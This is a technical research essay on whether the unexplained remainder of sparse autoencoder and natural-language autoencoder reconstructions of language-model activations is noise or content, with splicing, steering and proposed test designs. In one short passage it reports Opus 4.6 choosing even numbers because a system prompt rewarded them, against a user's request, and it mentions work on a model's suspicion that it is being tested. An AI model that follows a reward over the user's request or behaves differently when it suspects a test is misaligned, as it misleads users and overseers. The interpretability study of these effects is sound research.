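Reconstructions are unusual partly because they shrink towards the average activation. The best guess from a text is an average of activations, and averaging cancels out differences. If the reconstructor always made this guess, the variance of the reconstructions would be the FVE times the variance of the activations. At an FVE of 0.7, the reconstructions' typical distance from μ would be √0.7, or 84 per cent, of the activations' typical distance.

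NLAs rescale vectors to a fixed length, which gives reconstructions the right length but still leaves them too close to the mean. In the worked example from the first section, where unit-length activations have a variance of 0.5, the average cosine between an activation and the mean direction corresponds to 45 degrees. For ideal reconstructions of unit length, it would correspond to about 40 degrees.

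A best guess can also fall between states that are normally distinct in the model. If the text doesn't show whether a subject is singular or plural, the reconstruction falls somewhere between the two, and the model may never have processed an activation like that.

Researchers use three main controls:

- **A random error of equal size.** They add a vector to the original activation that is as long as the remainder but points in a random direction.
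- **An error with matching covariance.** They add a vector of that length whose direction follows the natural variation of activations, so it lies mostly where activations differ from one another.
- **A rescaled reconstruction.** They stretch the reconstruction to the original activation's length, to see whether shrinkage caused the damage.

The random error is a weak baseline. In d dimensions, a random vector puts on average only k/d of its squared length into any given set of k orthogonal directions. If the later layers of GPT-2 small depended mainly on 50 of its 768 dimensions, about 93 per cent of a random error's squared length would fall in the other dimensions, where it would do little harm. A reconstruction error could then do more damage than a random one just because it lies in the part of the space that activations use.

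### SAE errors and random errors

Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions with random errors of the same size on GPT-2 small, using about two million tokens and splicing one layer at a time. Reconstructions of the residual stream changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random errors, as measured by KL divergence, and raised the loss two to four times as much. Rescaling the reconstructions didn't remove the gap, so shrinkage in length was not the cause. For SAEs trained on the output of the attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, perhaps because replacing the residual stream replaces the summed output of all earlier layers.

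SAE errors might do more damage than random ones because errors at neighbouring tokens resemble one another and add up, while random errors cancel. Gurnee tested this by replacing the activation at a single token, the 32nd in each passage, and tracking the effect over the next 16. At the replaced token, the SAE error still had more than twice the effect of a random error. The gap varied widely between tokens, with many reconstructions doing about as much damage as a random error and others far more. A token's rarity didn't predict the size of the gap.

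Gurnee took the result as a sign that SAE errors are systematic and that SAEs may miss important parts of what the model represents. A commenter drew nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that errors from even a good SAE would do more damage than random noise of the same size. If later layers read an activation along certain directions and suppress small interference, a random error barely disturbs any of those readings. But when an SAE has found the right directions and gets some strengths slightly wrong, its whole error falls on a few readings, where it can change what the model computes.

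Others suspected that the baseline was the problem, and Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested better ones on the same model. One baseline changed activations in the direction of the difference between two artificial activations, drawn with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Another used the difference between two real activations. Compared with either baseline, SAE errors no longer looked exceptionally harmful. At layer 6 the effects were nearly the same, though other layers varied considerably. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* also found that the model is more sensitive to changes towards activations it produces itself than to changes in random directions.

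This explained the puzzling result about SAE errors, but it doesn't help the noise account much. If the remainder were noise, it should do clearly less damage than a difference of the same size between two real activations, but at layer 6 it did about as much. Some of that damage could still come from the resulting vector being unusual, since a real activation plus the difference between two others may be a vector that the model never produces.

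Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. These SAEs generally make larger errors than ordinary ones but disturb the output less. When Lee and Heimersheim artificially lengthened the errors, the output changed little up to a length of about 50, then changed steeply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. So an autoencoder can drop a good deal of the variation in an activation with little effect on the output, if it is trained to distinguish that variation from the rest. Ordinary SAEs and NLAs are trained on squared distance, which doesn't make this distinction. However, a model that runs on end-to-end reconstructions may reach the same output through different computations.

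### What SAE errors contribute to one task

A total loss doesn't show what the remainder contributes. In 2025, researchers tried to find this out for one task in Gemma 2 2B. The model had to choose a verb form that agreed with "girls" after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". An earlier study had traced how SAE features at successive layers lead to the answer, but it had to include the SAE errors as unexplained parts of the circuit, and some of them mattered a lot.

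The researchers replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word with their dataset averages in all but the last two layers. They scored the model's preference for the right verb so that 1 meant its normal strength and 0 meant the strength left after averaging out the whole circuit. Replacing the errors lowered the score to 0.13. When the researchers then restored about 25 SAE features in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values, with the errors still averaged out, the score rose to roughly 0.8.

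Most of the errors' effect therefore passed through features that SAEs capture a few layers later. The researchers suggest that the errors hold unfinished steps towards those features, spread across several layers. That would fit the fourth account, in which the content comes before a concept, although the finished concept here, a plural subject, is ordinary. They also consider that the errors may contain complete features that the SAEs failed to learn. Restoring the later features would repair the output in either case.

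The experiment covered one grammatical pattern and used only 16,433 of the 50,538 prompts, those on which the model was confident. Including the other prompts had made the scores erratic, because the scores are divided by the model's normal preference, and dividing by a tiny preference can produce almost any number.

A commenter asked whether the linear or the nonlinear part of the error, as Engels and colleagues define them, caused the effect. If only the nonlinear part mattered, the errors might only keep the activation looking normal, and without them later layers might fail to compute the plural feature simply because their input was strange. One of the researchers answered that inserting the errors from a matching prompt with the other verb form pushed the model towards that form. An error that merely made activations look normal should not favour one verb over another. The commenter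 agreed that this greatly weakened the explanation, though strangeness could still account for part of the effect. The exchange didn't settle how much of the effect comes from each part of the error.

Swapping in the error from a closely matched prompt gives better evidence of content than deleting the error. The swap mainly changes the information in the activation, whereas deletion also changes how natural the activation looks.

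### Less variance explained, better behaviour

Results from 2026 make it harder to judge a remainder by its size. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *RESAE*, trained SAEs on what each layer adds. Much of a later layer's activation is predictable from an earlier one, because the residual stream carries it forward. They fitted an affine map from the earlier activation to the later one and trained the later SAE only on the part that the map failed to predict:

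h_later − (A h_earlier + c)

They rebuilt the full activation by adding the SAE's output to the map's prediction from the reconstructed earlier layer. They compared this method with ordinary SAEs while replacing several layers of a model at once.

| | Ordinary SAEs | SAEs trained on what each layer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, variance explained | 82–90% | 78–86% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rise in loss when each altered layer feeds the next | 1.59–2.37 nats | 0.74–1.09 nats |

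The new SAEs explain less variance in both models, yet the models predict text better when running on their reconstructions. Some of the gain in Gemma arises because earlier splices alter the activations that later SAEs receive, making them unlike the data an ordinary SAE was trained on. The new method first subtracts the predictable effects of those splices. But the new SAEs also did better when every SAE received a clean activation from an unaltered run. In that test, replacing the selected layers of Gemma raised the loss by only 0.026 to 0.058 nats.

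The comparison isn't quite even, because the new method builds each layer on the reconstruction of the one before. A later layer therefore benefits from the features chosen at every earlier layer as well as its own, while an ordinary SAE has only the features chosen at its own layer. Even so, ordinary SAEs did better in Pythia when very few features could be active and each altered layer fed the next. They were also usually better at removing an unwanted association without harming the rest of a task.

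Still, the method leaves a larger remainder that matters less, which Poduval and colleagues attribute to the gap between variance and importance described earlier. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log on SAEs at middle layers, describes the opposite pattern, in which explained variance looks better in larger models at the same sparsity but splicing does more harm. It attributes the apparent improvement to activation variance growing with model size.

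In some models, a single direction can cause much of the added loss from splicing. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes an experiment in which researchers restored the direction of highest variance separately, so the SAE no longer had to reconstruct it. The added loss fell by 44 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats, and by 11 per cent or less in the other eight models. These results give little support to the earlier defence of the noise account, that a few directions cause nearly all the added loss, because more than half of it remained even in Qwen.

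### Steering with edited text

NLAs allow a different kind of intervention, because a person can edit the text before passing it to the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, with "grab it" as the line's last words. At the line break, the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the text. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation at the line break.

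When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But it worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

They also tried direct replacement, in which they swapped the original activation for the edited reconstruction, rescaled to the original's length. This didn't change Opus 4.6's behaviour. On Haiku 3.5, they used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning, and the replacement consistently made the model produce "mouse".

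To see how the two interventions differ, write e for the remainder and Δ for the difference between the edited and original reconstructions. Ignoring the rescaling,

steering: h + sΔ = r(t) + e + sΔ

replacement: r(t′) = r(t) + Δ

where t′ is the edited text and s is the strength of the push. Steering keeps the remainder and can enlarge the edit. Replacement deletes the remainder and applies the edit once, at its natural size. Only replacement is a form of splicing.

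Replacement deleted the remainder too, so its failure on Opus 4.6 doesn't show that the remainder held the plan to write "rabbit". If the plan had existed only in that activation, whether in the part the text explained or in the remainder, the model should have lost it. Since the model's behaviour didn't change, either the information reached later tokens some other way, or the edited reconstruction still pointed towards "rabbit".

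Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give three possible reasons why the steering only partly worked, and they suspect similar reasons for the failed replacement. The plan may matter most at a different layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may have rebuilt it imperfectly. In the first two cases, the model would have another way to produce the rhyme. Replacing the activation two-thirds of the way up the model leaves the lower layers at the line break unchanged, and the model can still use them through attention when it processes later tokens. It can also attend to "grab it" and work out the rhyme again.

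The size of the edit is another possible reason. "Rabbit" endings disappeared when the added vector was at least half as long as the activation. Two vectors of equal length differ by half their length when they are about 29 degrees apart. The two texts differed by only a few words, so their reconstructions may well have been closer together than that.

The success on Haiku 3.5 supports the explanation about layers, although the model also differed. It is also one of the few direct signs that a model can sometimes work without an NLA's remainder. The researchers deleted everything that the edited text didn't convey at that token, and the model still finished the line with the intended rhyme. But this was one token in a short poem, and the rhyme was what the text described best. The result gives little idea of what the model would lose if researchers did the same at every token of a long calculation.

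In a second steering experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text, without aiming to make the model write either word, and added the resulting difference at a single token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a push in a random direction, so the text had captured something that influenced the choice. However, the SAE work showed that a random direction is an easy control to beat, and the model's original preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt.

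Steering can succeed even where the reconstructions are poor. Vitenko (2026, *VERS*) trained an NLA for Qwen3-1.7B that reached an FVE of 0.63 on web and chat text but only 0.30 on the model's written reasoning. At 35 points in one solution where the model was about to express doubt, Vitenko edited the NLA's texts so that they described the model continuing instead. Adding the average of the resulting activation differences at paragraph breaks shortened the model's answers to school mathematics problems by 46 per cent, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

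The steering worked even though the NLA left about 70 per cent of the variance in such activations unexplained. Steering never removed that 70 per cent, so its success is not evidence that the model could work without it. Vitenko also didn't test whether the edits needed the NLA's description of the activation. Generic handwritten sentences might have produced a similar direction.

### The missing measurement for NLAs

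No published work appears to report a splicing loss for an NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Bazzani and Mossing, and Lek and colleagues all measure how closely the reconstructions match the original activations and what a reader can learn from the text, but not how well the model predicts the next token when it runs on the reconstructions. The computation required may be part of the reason. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so repeating Gurnee's main experiment on two million tokens would require generating about a billion tokens.

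The SAE results don't settle the question for NLAs, because NLAs make a different kind of error. An SAE mostly omits features or gets their strengths wrong, while an NLA can also add false content. Lek and colleagues found that 76 to 93 per cent of the claims in the four released NLAs' explanations either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. If an explanation names the wrong university and the reconstructor encodes that name, the spliced activation will represent the wrong university instead of the right one. The false name could then make the model's predictions worse, even if leaving the name out would have done no harm.

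## Experiments that would separate the accounts

Splicing an NLA's reconstructions into a model would show how much the model depends on the remainder. It couldn't show why, because every account except the noise one predicts some damage. Six other proposed tests could narrow down the accounts. Researchers have already run parts of several, mostly with other tools.

| Test | Noise | Unsaid content | Continuous geometry | Before or outside concepts |
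|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transplant the remainder | Behaviour stays the same | Facts with ordinary names follow the donor | Exact values follow the donor, within the same named range | Behaviour changes, but no known property explains how |
| 2. Probe the remainder | Nothing, or traces that the model doesn't use | Named facts are readable | Numerical values are readable | Unlabelled units in later layers are predictable, named facts are not |
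| 3. Replace English with a code | Little gain | A gain that better-trained text can match | A small gain, mostly in graded quantities | A large gain that readable text never matches |
| 4. Sweep length, training and reconstructor size | FVE levels off below 1, and splicing is then harmless | FVE keeps rising towards 1 | FVE rises slowly as the text gives finer values | FVE levels off below 1, and splicing still does harm |
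| 5. Compare separately trained NLAs | Remainders agree | Remainders differ, unless the NLAs had the same warm start | Remainders involve the same quantities but differ in detail | Remainders agree |
| 6. Allow numerals and new words | No gain that improves splicing | Little gain over ordinary words | Numerals help the reconstructor and a reader | New words help the reconstructor, and readers need examples to use them, if they can at all |

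In all of these experiments, researchers should average the reconstructions from several texts for each activation, because the verbalizer samples its text at random. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues averaged over five when they built their vector for changing "reward" to "penalty". Researchers should also subtract any constant offset and exclude a few extreme tokens. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that the first token of every text sample has an activation ten to a hundred times longer than ordinary ones, and that Qwen3-8B sometimes has a second such token. At layers 6 to 15 of that model, fewer than one in a thousand tokens are of this kind, but they account for essentially all of an SAE's reconstruction error. Rescaling activations to a common length, as NLAs do, stops these tokens from dominating the total error, but the directions of their activations may still be unusual.

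### Transplanting the remainder

The first test takes two prompts that lead to different answers, a recipient A and a donor B. Researchers record both activations at the last token before the answer. They then run A again, replacing its activation at that token with

h′ = r(t_A) + e_B, where e_B = h_B − r(t_B)

and measure how much the model's preference shifts from A's answer towards B's. If the remainder is noise, nothing should shift.

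Writing out e_B gives h′ = h_B + [r(t_A) − r(t_B)], so the transplant is the donor's activation plus the difference between the two reconstructions. Choosing prompts whose activations the NLA describes in the same way keeps the bracket close to zero. Then h′ is almost exactly h_B, a vector that the model itself produced, so there is little risk that an unnatural input causes the result. For example, an NLA might describe two lines of print as "nearly full" when one has 42 characters and the other 47. If swapping their activations changes whether the model breaks the line, the description omits something that the model uses.

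When the descriptions differ, the experiment needs two controls. The first uses the remainder from a donor that leads to the same answer as A, and measures how much any foreign remainder disturbs the model. The second uses a random vector with the same length and covariance as the remainder, and measures how much of the effect does not depend on the remainder's particular content. Blasi Núñez and colleagues offer a useful scale for both, dividing the squared distance between two activations by the variance over neutral prompts. A value of 1 means the shift is as large as the typical spread between those prompts.

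The closest precedent, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used the J-space instead of an NLA's text. For 90 questions with an unstated middle step, the researchers built a vector for that step and split it into a J-space part and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of cases, and swapping the rest did so in 28 per cent. When they repeated the second swap with the relevant J-space coordinates held at their original values, the rate fell to 6 per cent. Most of the effect came from later layers turning the rest of the vector back into concepts that the model could name. A transplant needs a similar control, because a remainder that affects the answer only through this conversion is probably an early or duplicate form of something nameable.

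A negative result is weak evidence for noise, since the model may get the same information from earlier tokens through attention. A positive result can also be ambiguous if the donor and recipient differ in several properties, so they should differ in only one at a time. Šekrst and Geld raise a similar problem with a different experiment, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied how strongly a model should suspect that it was being tested. The NLA's texts changed as expected, but Šekrst and Geld point out that a state recording only how artificial the prompt looked would have changed in the same way.

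### Probing the remainder

Probes can help identify what a transplant has moved. The targets should include named properties, such as a verb's tense or who is speaking, and numbers, such as a character count. Properties without names are harder to test, because somebody has to supply the right answers to train the probe. One solution is to predict the activity of later-layer units that automatic labelling has failed to describe, since researchers can measure that activity without knowing what the units respond to.

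A probe trained on the remainder can succeed even if the reconstruction has lost no information. For example, if the reconstruction of an activation h is always 0.8h, the remainder is 0.2h, and a probe can read from it anything it could read from h. The control is to train one probe on the reconstruction and another on the reconstruction and remainder together. This comparison shows that the reconstruction was missing something only if the second probe does better. Subtracting the average activation for the current token also prevents a probe from succeeding merely by recognising the token.

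Researchers have already encountered several other shortcuts. Dingeto trained linear readouts to report which of 512 chosen words a text contained. Because each word was rare, the readouts reached a low training error by always answering "absent", and newly trained probes could then read none of the words. Giving rare cases more weight solved the problem. When Denamganaï tested whether a hint had caused a model's answer, the test sets had to exclude a shortcut that relied on knowing the right answers. In The Pile, a large collection of mixed text, the second extreme token in Qwen3-8B is usually a digit, so a probe for numbers could learn to recognise that token's unusual vector instead of the number.

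Denamganaï and Dingeto trained their probes on whole activations, so they ran only part of this test. Even the full test would not show that the model uses what a probe finds, because probes can also detect interference between features. A researcher could check for such use by transplanting only the part of the remainder that lies along the probe's direction.

### Replacing English with a code

An NLA might do badly because its text carries too few bits, or because English encodes the content poorly. To tell these apart, a researcher can replace the text with arbitrary symbols that carry the same amount of information. If the text carries 400 bits about each activation, as in the earlier capacity example, the replacement could be 40 symbols from a set of 1,024, at 10 bits each. Matching the number of tokens instead would be a mistake, because a 200-token sequence from a vocabulary of 150,000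 can hold about 3,400 bits. Symbols with that capacity would easily do better than the text even if English were perfectly suited to the content.

The hard part is measuring how many bits the text carries. The mutual information is the average of

log₂ [p(t|h) / p(t)]

over activations and their texts. The verbalizer supplies p(t|h), the probability of writing t for this activation. Nobody can compute p(t), the probability of the text across all activations, but a language model trained on the verbalizer's texts can estimate it. On average, any error in this estimate makes the result too high. The symbols therefore get at least as many bits as the text really carried. This makes a failure to improve on English quite informative, while a small improvement could come from the extra bits.

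The symbol code and the verbalizer also differ in training, since researchers can train a symbol code with gradients, while a verbalizer learns more slowly, from rewards. A third version would separate the effect of training from the effect of readability by using the ordinary vocabulary and the same rewards as the verbalizer, but with no penalty for unreadable text. Comparing this version with the standard NLA would show how much reconstruction accuracy is lost by keeping the text readable, provided that both carry the same number of bits. Any gap between it and the symbol code would mostly reflect the method of training. The reconstructor should start from the same weights in all three, although this gives English an advantage, since those weights already encode what English words mean.

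Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' garbled early runs resemble the third version and suggest that keeping the text readable makes reconstruction worse. But the researchers didn't fix the number of bits, so the garbled texts may have carried more information. Even if garbled text gave better reconstructions at equal capacity, that wouldn't prove that English can't express the missing content, because the verbalizer may have described it badly. The test is therefore most useful once better training no longer improves the readable text.

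### Finding where the FVE levels off

The fourth test varies the text length, the amount of training and the size of the reconstructor, and estimates the limit that FVE approaches as each increases. The three need to be treated separately because longer texts and more training of the verbalizer can add information to the text, while a larger reconstructor can only use information already there.

Existing results give few points on these curves. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* found that texts of up to 150 tokens scored only slightly better than texts from the NLA trained only on last paragraphs. The curve could rise further if a better verbalizer learned to use the available length.

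An easier way to look for content that a longer text could include is to scale the remainder up to the length of an ordinary activation, give it to the verbalizer, and see whether the resulting second text improves the reconstruction. Verbalizers can handle some vectors that no model produced. Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined the activations for three words, as in the analogy "king minus man plus woman". When they took the activations at the words themselves, the verbalizer named the word that completes the analogy in 80 to 87 per cent of texts and almost never named the subtracted word. When they took them at a later position, where the chat format names the speaker, it mentioned none of the words. If the second text improved the reconstruction more than texts for random vectors with the same covariance did, that would be good evidence that the first text left out content. If it did not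 help, the result would be harder to interpret, because the verbalizer may fail on a remainder, which is a stranger input than a combination of word activations.

A curve can also level off for reasons unrelated to the activation. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) describes the reverse task, in which a model stores a document as K vectors and then rebuilds the text. With 64 vectors, the copies kept the topic and structure but had the wrong words throughout, including proper nouns. With 256, the copies were good at every document length. With 1,024, short documents got worse again, mostly because the model failed to stop. Of 126 short documents, 37 were rebuilt poorly, and 30 of those ran on into filler. A longer code can therefore perform worse because the model hasn't learned to use it, and a sweep that stopped there would underestimate the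 limit.

NLA texts somewhat resemble the 64-vector copies, with correct themes but wrong names. The cause may differ, though, because a length penalty has made NLA texts shorter without lowering the FVE. To rule out copied input and private codes, researchers should repeat the sweep's measurements on paraphrased texts with the copied passages removed.

### Comparing separately trained autoencoders

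If the remainder is mostly content that the verbalizer could have expressed but didn't, two NLAs trained separately on the same layer should leave out partly different things. Both should leave out any content that no verbalizer can express. The correlation between their remainders, ρ, is a natural measure of this overlap. It is 1 if the remainders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

Averaging the two reconstructions gives ρ without a direct comparison. If each NLA leaves a share u of the variance unexplained, the average leaves

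u(1 + ρ)/2

When each NLA leaves 30% of the variance unexplained (u = 0.30), averaging their reconstructions would give an FVE of 0.85 if the remainders were uncorrelated, and 0.775 if their correlation ρ were 0.5. If both NLAs missed exactly the same things, the FVE would stay at 0.70.

Suitable NLAs already exist: Bazzani and Mossing's runs with different random seeds, and the normal and mostly untruthful NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B from the study of false warm starts. NLAs that learn from the same summaries may omit the same things because Claude never mentioned them, and a high ρ would then not reflect the limits of language. The Qwen2.5-7B pair would be especially useful because its NLAs learned from different summaries, which reduces this risk in a way that changing only the random seed does not.

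As with SAEs, agreement would not show that the shared remainder matters, because noise in the activation would also raise ρ. The test mainly detects omissions specific to one NLA's training run.

### Numerals and new words

The last test gives the verbalizer a better language. One version encourages it to write numerals. Another adds a few hundred invented, initially meaningless words and exempts them from the penalty for unusual text. A third version gets neither change but has the same length limit and amount of training, so any difference comes from the vocabulary.

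A rise in FVE alone would not be enough for a positive result, because the new vocabulary could become a private code. For each new word, a reader who had no part in the training should see passages where the verbalizer used it and passages where it didn't, then predict whether the verbalizer will use it in other passages. Readers should also answer questions about the model's next output from the verbalizer's text alone. As a control, the researcher can swap the numerals or new words between texts and check that the answers get worse.

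The questions need careful wording, because matching words can evidently be mistaken for understanding. Denamganaï used reconstructors to pick out true accounts of a conversation from altered ones, with the NLA's texts as evidence. When the true account kept its original wording, the reconstructors closed about 18 per cent of the gap to a perfect score for Qwen and at most 28 per cent for Gemma. When the true account was paraphrased, they showed no significant gain. The incorrect alternatives should also be close to the truth, like Lek and colleagues' pairs of sentences in which the lender and the borrower change places.

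Readers and reconstructors may get different information even from ordinary words. In one of Lek and colleagues' examples, the source text gives a performer's real surname as Grizzell. The released Qwen NLA suggested several wrong names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These names would mislead a reader, but the reconstructor might get some information about the spelling from the repeated letters. A new vocabulary would create many more opportunities for this kind of mismatch.

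If readers can use the numerals, the missing content was a value that ordinary wording had rounded off. If they can learn the new words, the content only lacked a name. The strongest evidence for unverbalizable content would be new words that improve both the reconstruction and the spliced model's output, but that several capable readers cannot use even with plenty of examples. The output must improve too because a new word could improve the reconstruction by naming a direction of pure noise.

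### A test case with known contents

These tests are easier to judge on activations whose contents are known. Suppose an artificial activation is the sum of 60 yes-or-no features, 25 circular quantities, and noise spread evenly over 300 dimensions, all at right angles to one another. Each feature and each circular quantity accounts for 1 per cent of the variance, and the noise accounts for the other 15 per cent. A simple program answers questions about the features and the exact angles, and ignores the noise.

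Let the text state every feature correctly and give one of three labels for each circle. Three labels preserve 68.4 per cent of a circle's variance, by the earlier formula, so with an ideal reconstructor

FVE = 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.684 = 0.771

The reconstruction leaves 22.9 per cent of the variance unexplained. Noise accounts for 15 points of this and lost angles for 7.9, so about a third of the remainder is content. With twelve labels, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rises to 0.844, close to the 0.85 ceiling set by the noise, and content falls to about 4 per cent of the remainder.

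| | Three labels | Twelve labels |
|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.771 | 0.844 |
| Share of the remainder that is content | 35% | 4% |
| Test 1: average change in an angle after a transplant between matching labels | 40° | 10° |
| Test 2: R² of a linear probe for a circle's position | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Test 2: success on the 60 named features | Chance | Chance |
| Test 3: FVE of an efficient code with the same number of bits | 0.794 | 0.846 |

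The transplant correctly shows that the program uses the remainder, but not how much of the remainder it uses. The angles would change by the same amount whether noise made up 1 per cent of the variance or 60 per cent. The result also depends on choosing donors with the same label as the recipient. Suppose the donor's circle has the next label round, and its true angle lies 60 degrees anticlockwise from the centre of that label's arc. Adding the donor's remainder to the recipient's reconstruction then turns the recipient's angle 71 degrees clockwise. If results were averaged over random pairs, such reversals could hide a real effect.

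The probe's R² equals the share of the circle's variance that the label doesn't capture, so it is almost zero with twelve labels. But the remainder and the label together still determine the exact angle, so a probe trained only on cases with the same label would recover the position perfectly. A probe trained on all cases could therefore miss content that a better-designed one would find.

In the third test, the text uses three labels per circle and carries about 100 bits (60 for the features and 40 for the circles). An efficient code that described the 25 angles jointly could reach 0.794 with the same number of bits, only 0.023 more than the text. The text loses the exact angles here because it uses too few bits for them, not because it is in English. Twelve labels per circle would need only 50 more bits.

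The fourth test shows this directly. With three, six and twelve labels, the FVE is 0.771, 0.828 and 0.844. The gain shrinks by a factor of three or four with each doubling, and extrapolating that trend gives a plateau at almost exactly 0.85. Seeing the plateau requires the third value, because assuming logarithmic growth from the first two would predict 0.885 for twelve labels. The FVE could still rise above the plateau, since a long enough text could start to describe the noise. Recovering half of the noise would take at least another 150 bits, as many as the twelve-label text uses for everything else.

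The example also shows why agreement between NLAs is easy to misread. Suppose two NLAs both use three labels but divide the circles at different, randomly chosen points. Their remainders would have a correlation of 0.76, mostly because both contain the same noise, which is variation that nothing uses. Without the noise, the correlation would be 0.32.

Researchers can also plant content in real activations, though these are less tidy. Bazzani and Mossing's injected concepts are a simple example. Dingeto went further with RECAP, a method that trains the model to keep chosen content readable. It attaches linear readouts to one layer during training and penalises the model when they fail to recover the content. After this training, new verbalizers for the small story models described earlier stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

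RECAP worked less completely on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. With 64 target words, independent probes detected the chosen words with a score of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP, where 0.5 is chance. A new verbalizer stated the content correctly only 44 to 46 per cent of the time. This setup would be a good trial for the second and fourth tests, because the content is known to be present and has ordinary names, yet the verbalizer often fails to state it. It is less suitable for transplants, since the model may keep the content readable for the readouts without using it for anything else.

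### Combining the tests

No single test can identify the right account, because different accounts sometimes predict the same result. Both noise and content without concepts leave a remainder that separately trained NLAs share and that longer texts don't remove. A transplant can separate those two, but it may give similar results for a fact that the verbalizer left out and one that English can't express. Probes can find only properties that somebody has supplied a target for. A gain from replacing English with symbols might reflect a limit of language or a badly trained verbalizer. Since one remainder may be a mixture, researchers also have to break the results down by type of content.

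Compute is a good guide to the order of the experiments, starting with those that need the least. Transplants between 1,000 pairs of prompts, with five 500-token texts for each activation, would require generating about 5 million tokens from an existing NLA. Training the Gemma-3-27B NLA took 576 processor-hours. A sweep over three text lengths and three reconstructor sizes would need nine such training runs, even if saved checkpoints covered the different amounts of training.

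A sensible programme would start by planting content in a small model to measure how large an effect each test can detect. It would then run ordinary splicing and transplants on a released NLA, at several kinds of token and on tasks that need exact values. If these tests detected the planted content but find no effect in the released NLA, noise becomes the leading account for that layer, and the more demanding tests can wait. If behaviour depends on the remainder, probes can help identify the information it carries, and comparing existing NLAs can show how much of the omission is specific to one training run.

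The sweep should come before the symbol test, because an NLA that is still improving doesn't give a fair measure of what English can express. If the FVE levels off while splicing still does harm, the symbol test can show whether the same number of bits could carry more of the activation. New words and numerals should come last, because they require new training and independent readers. That effort is worthwhile only if the model uses something that ordinary text from a well-trained NLA still misses.
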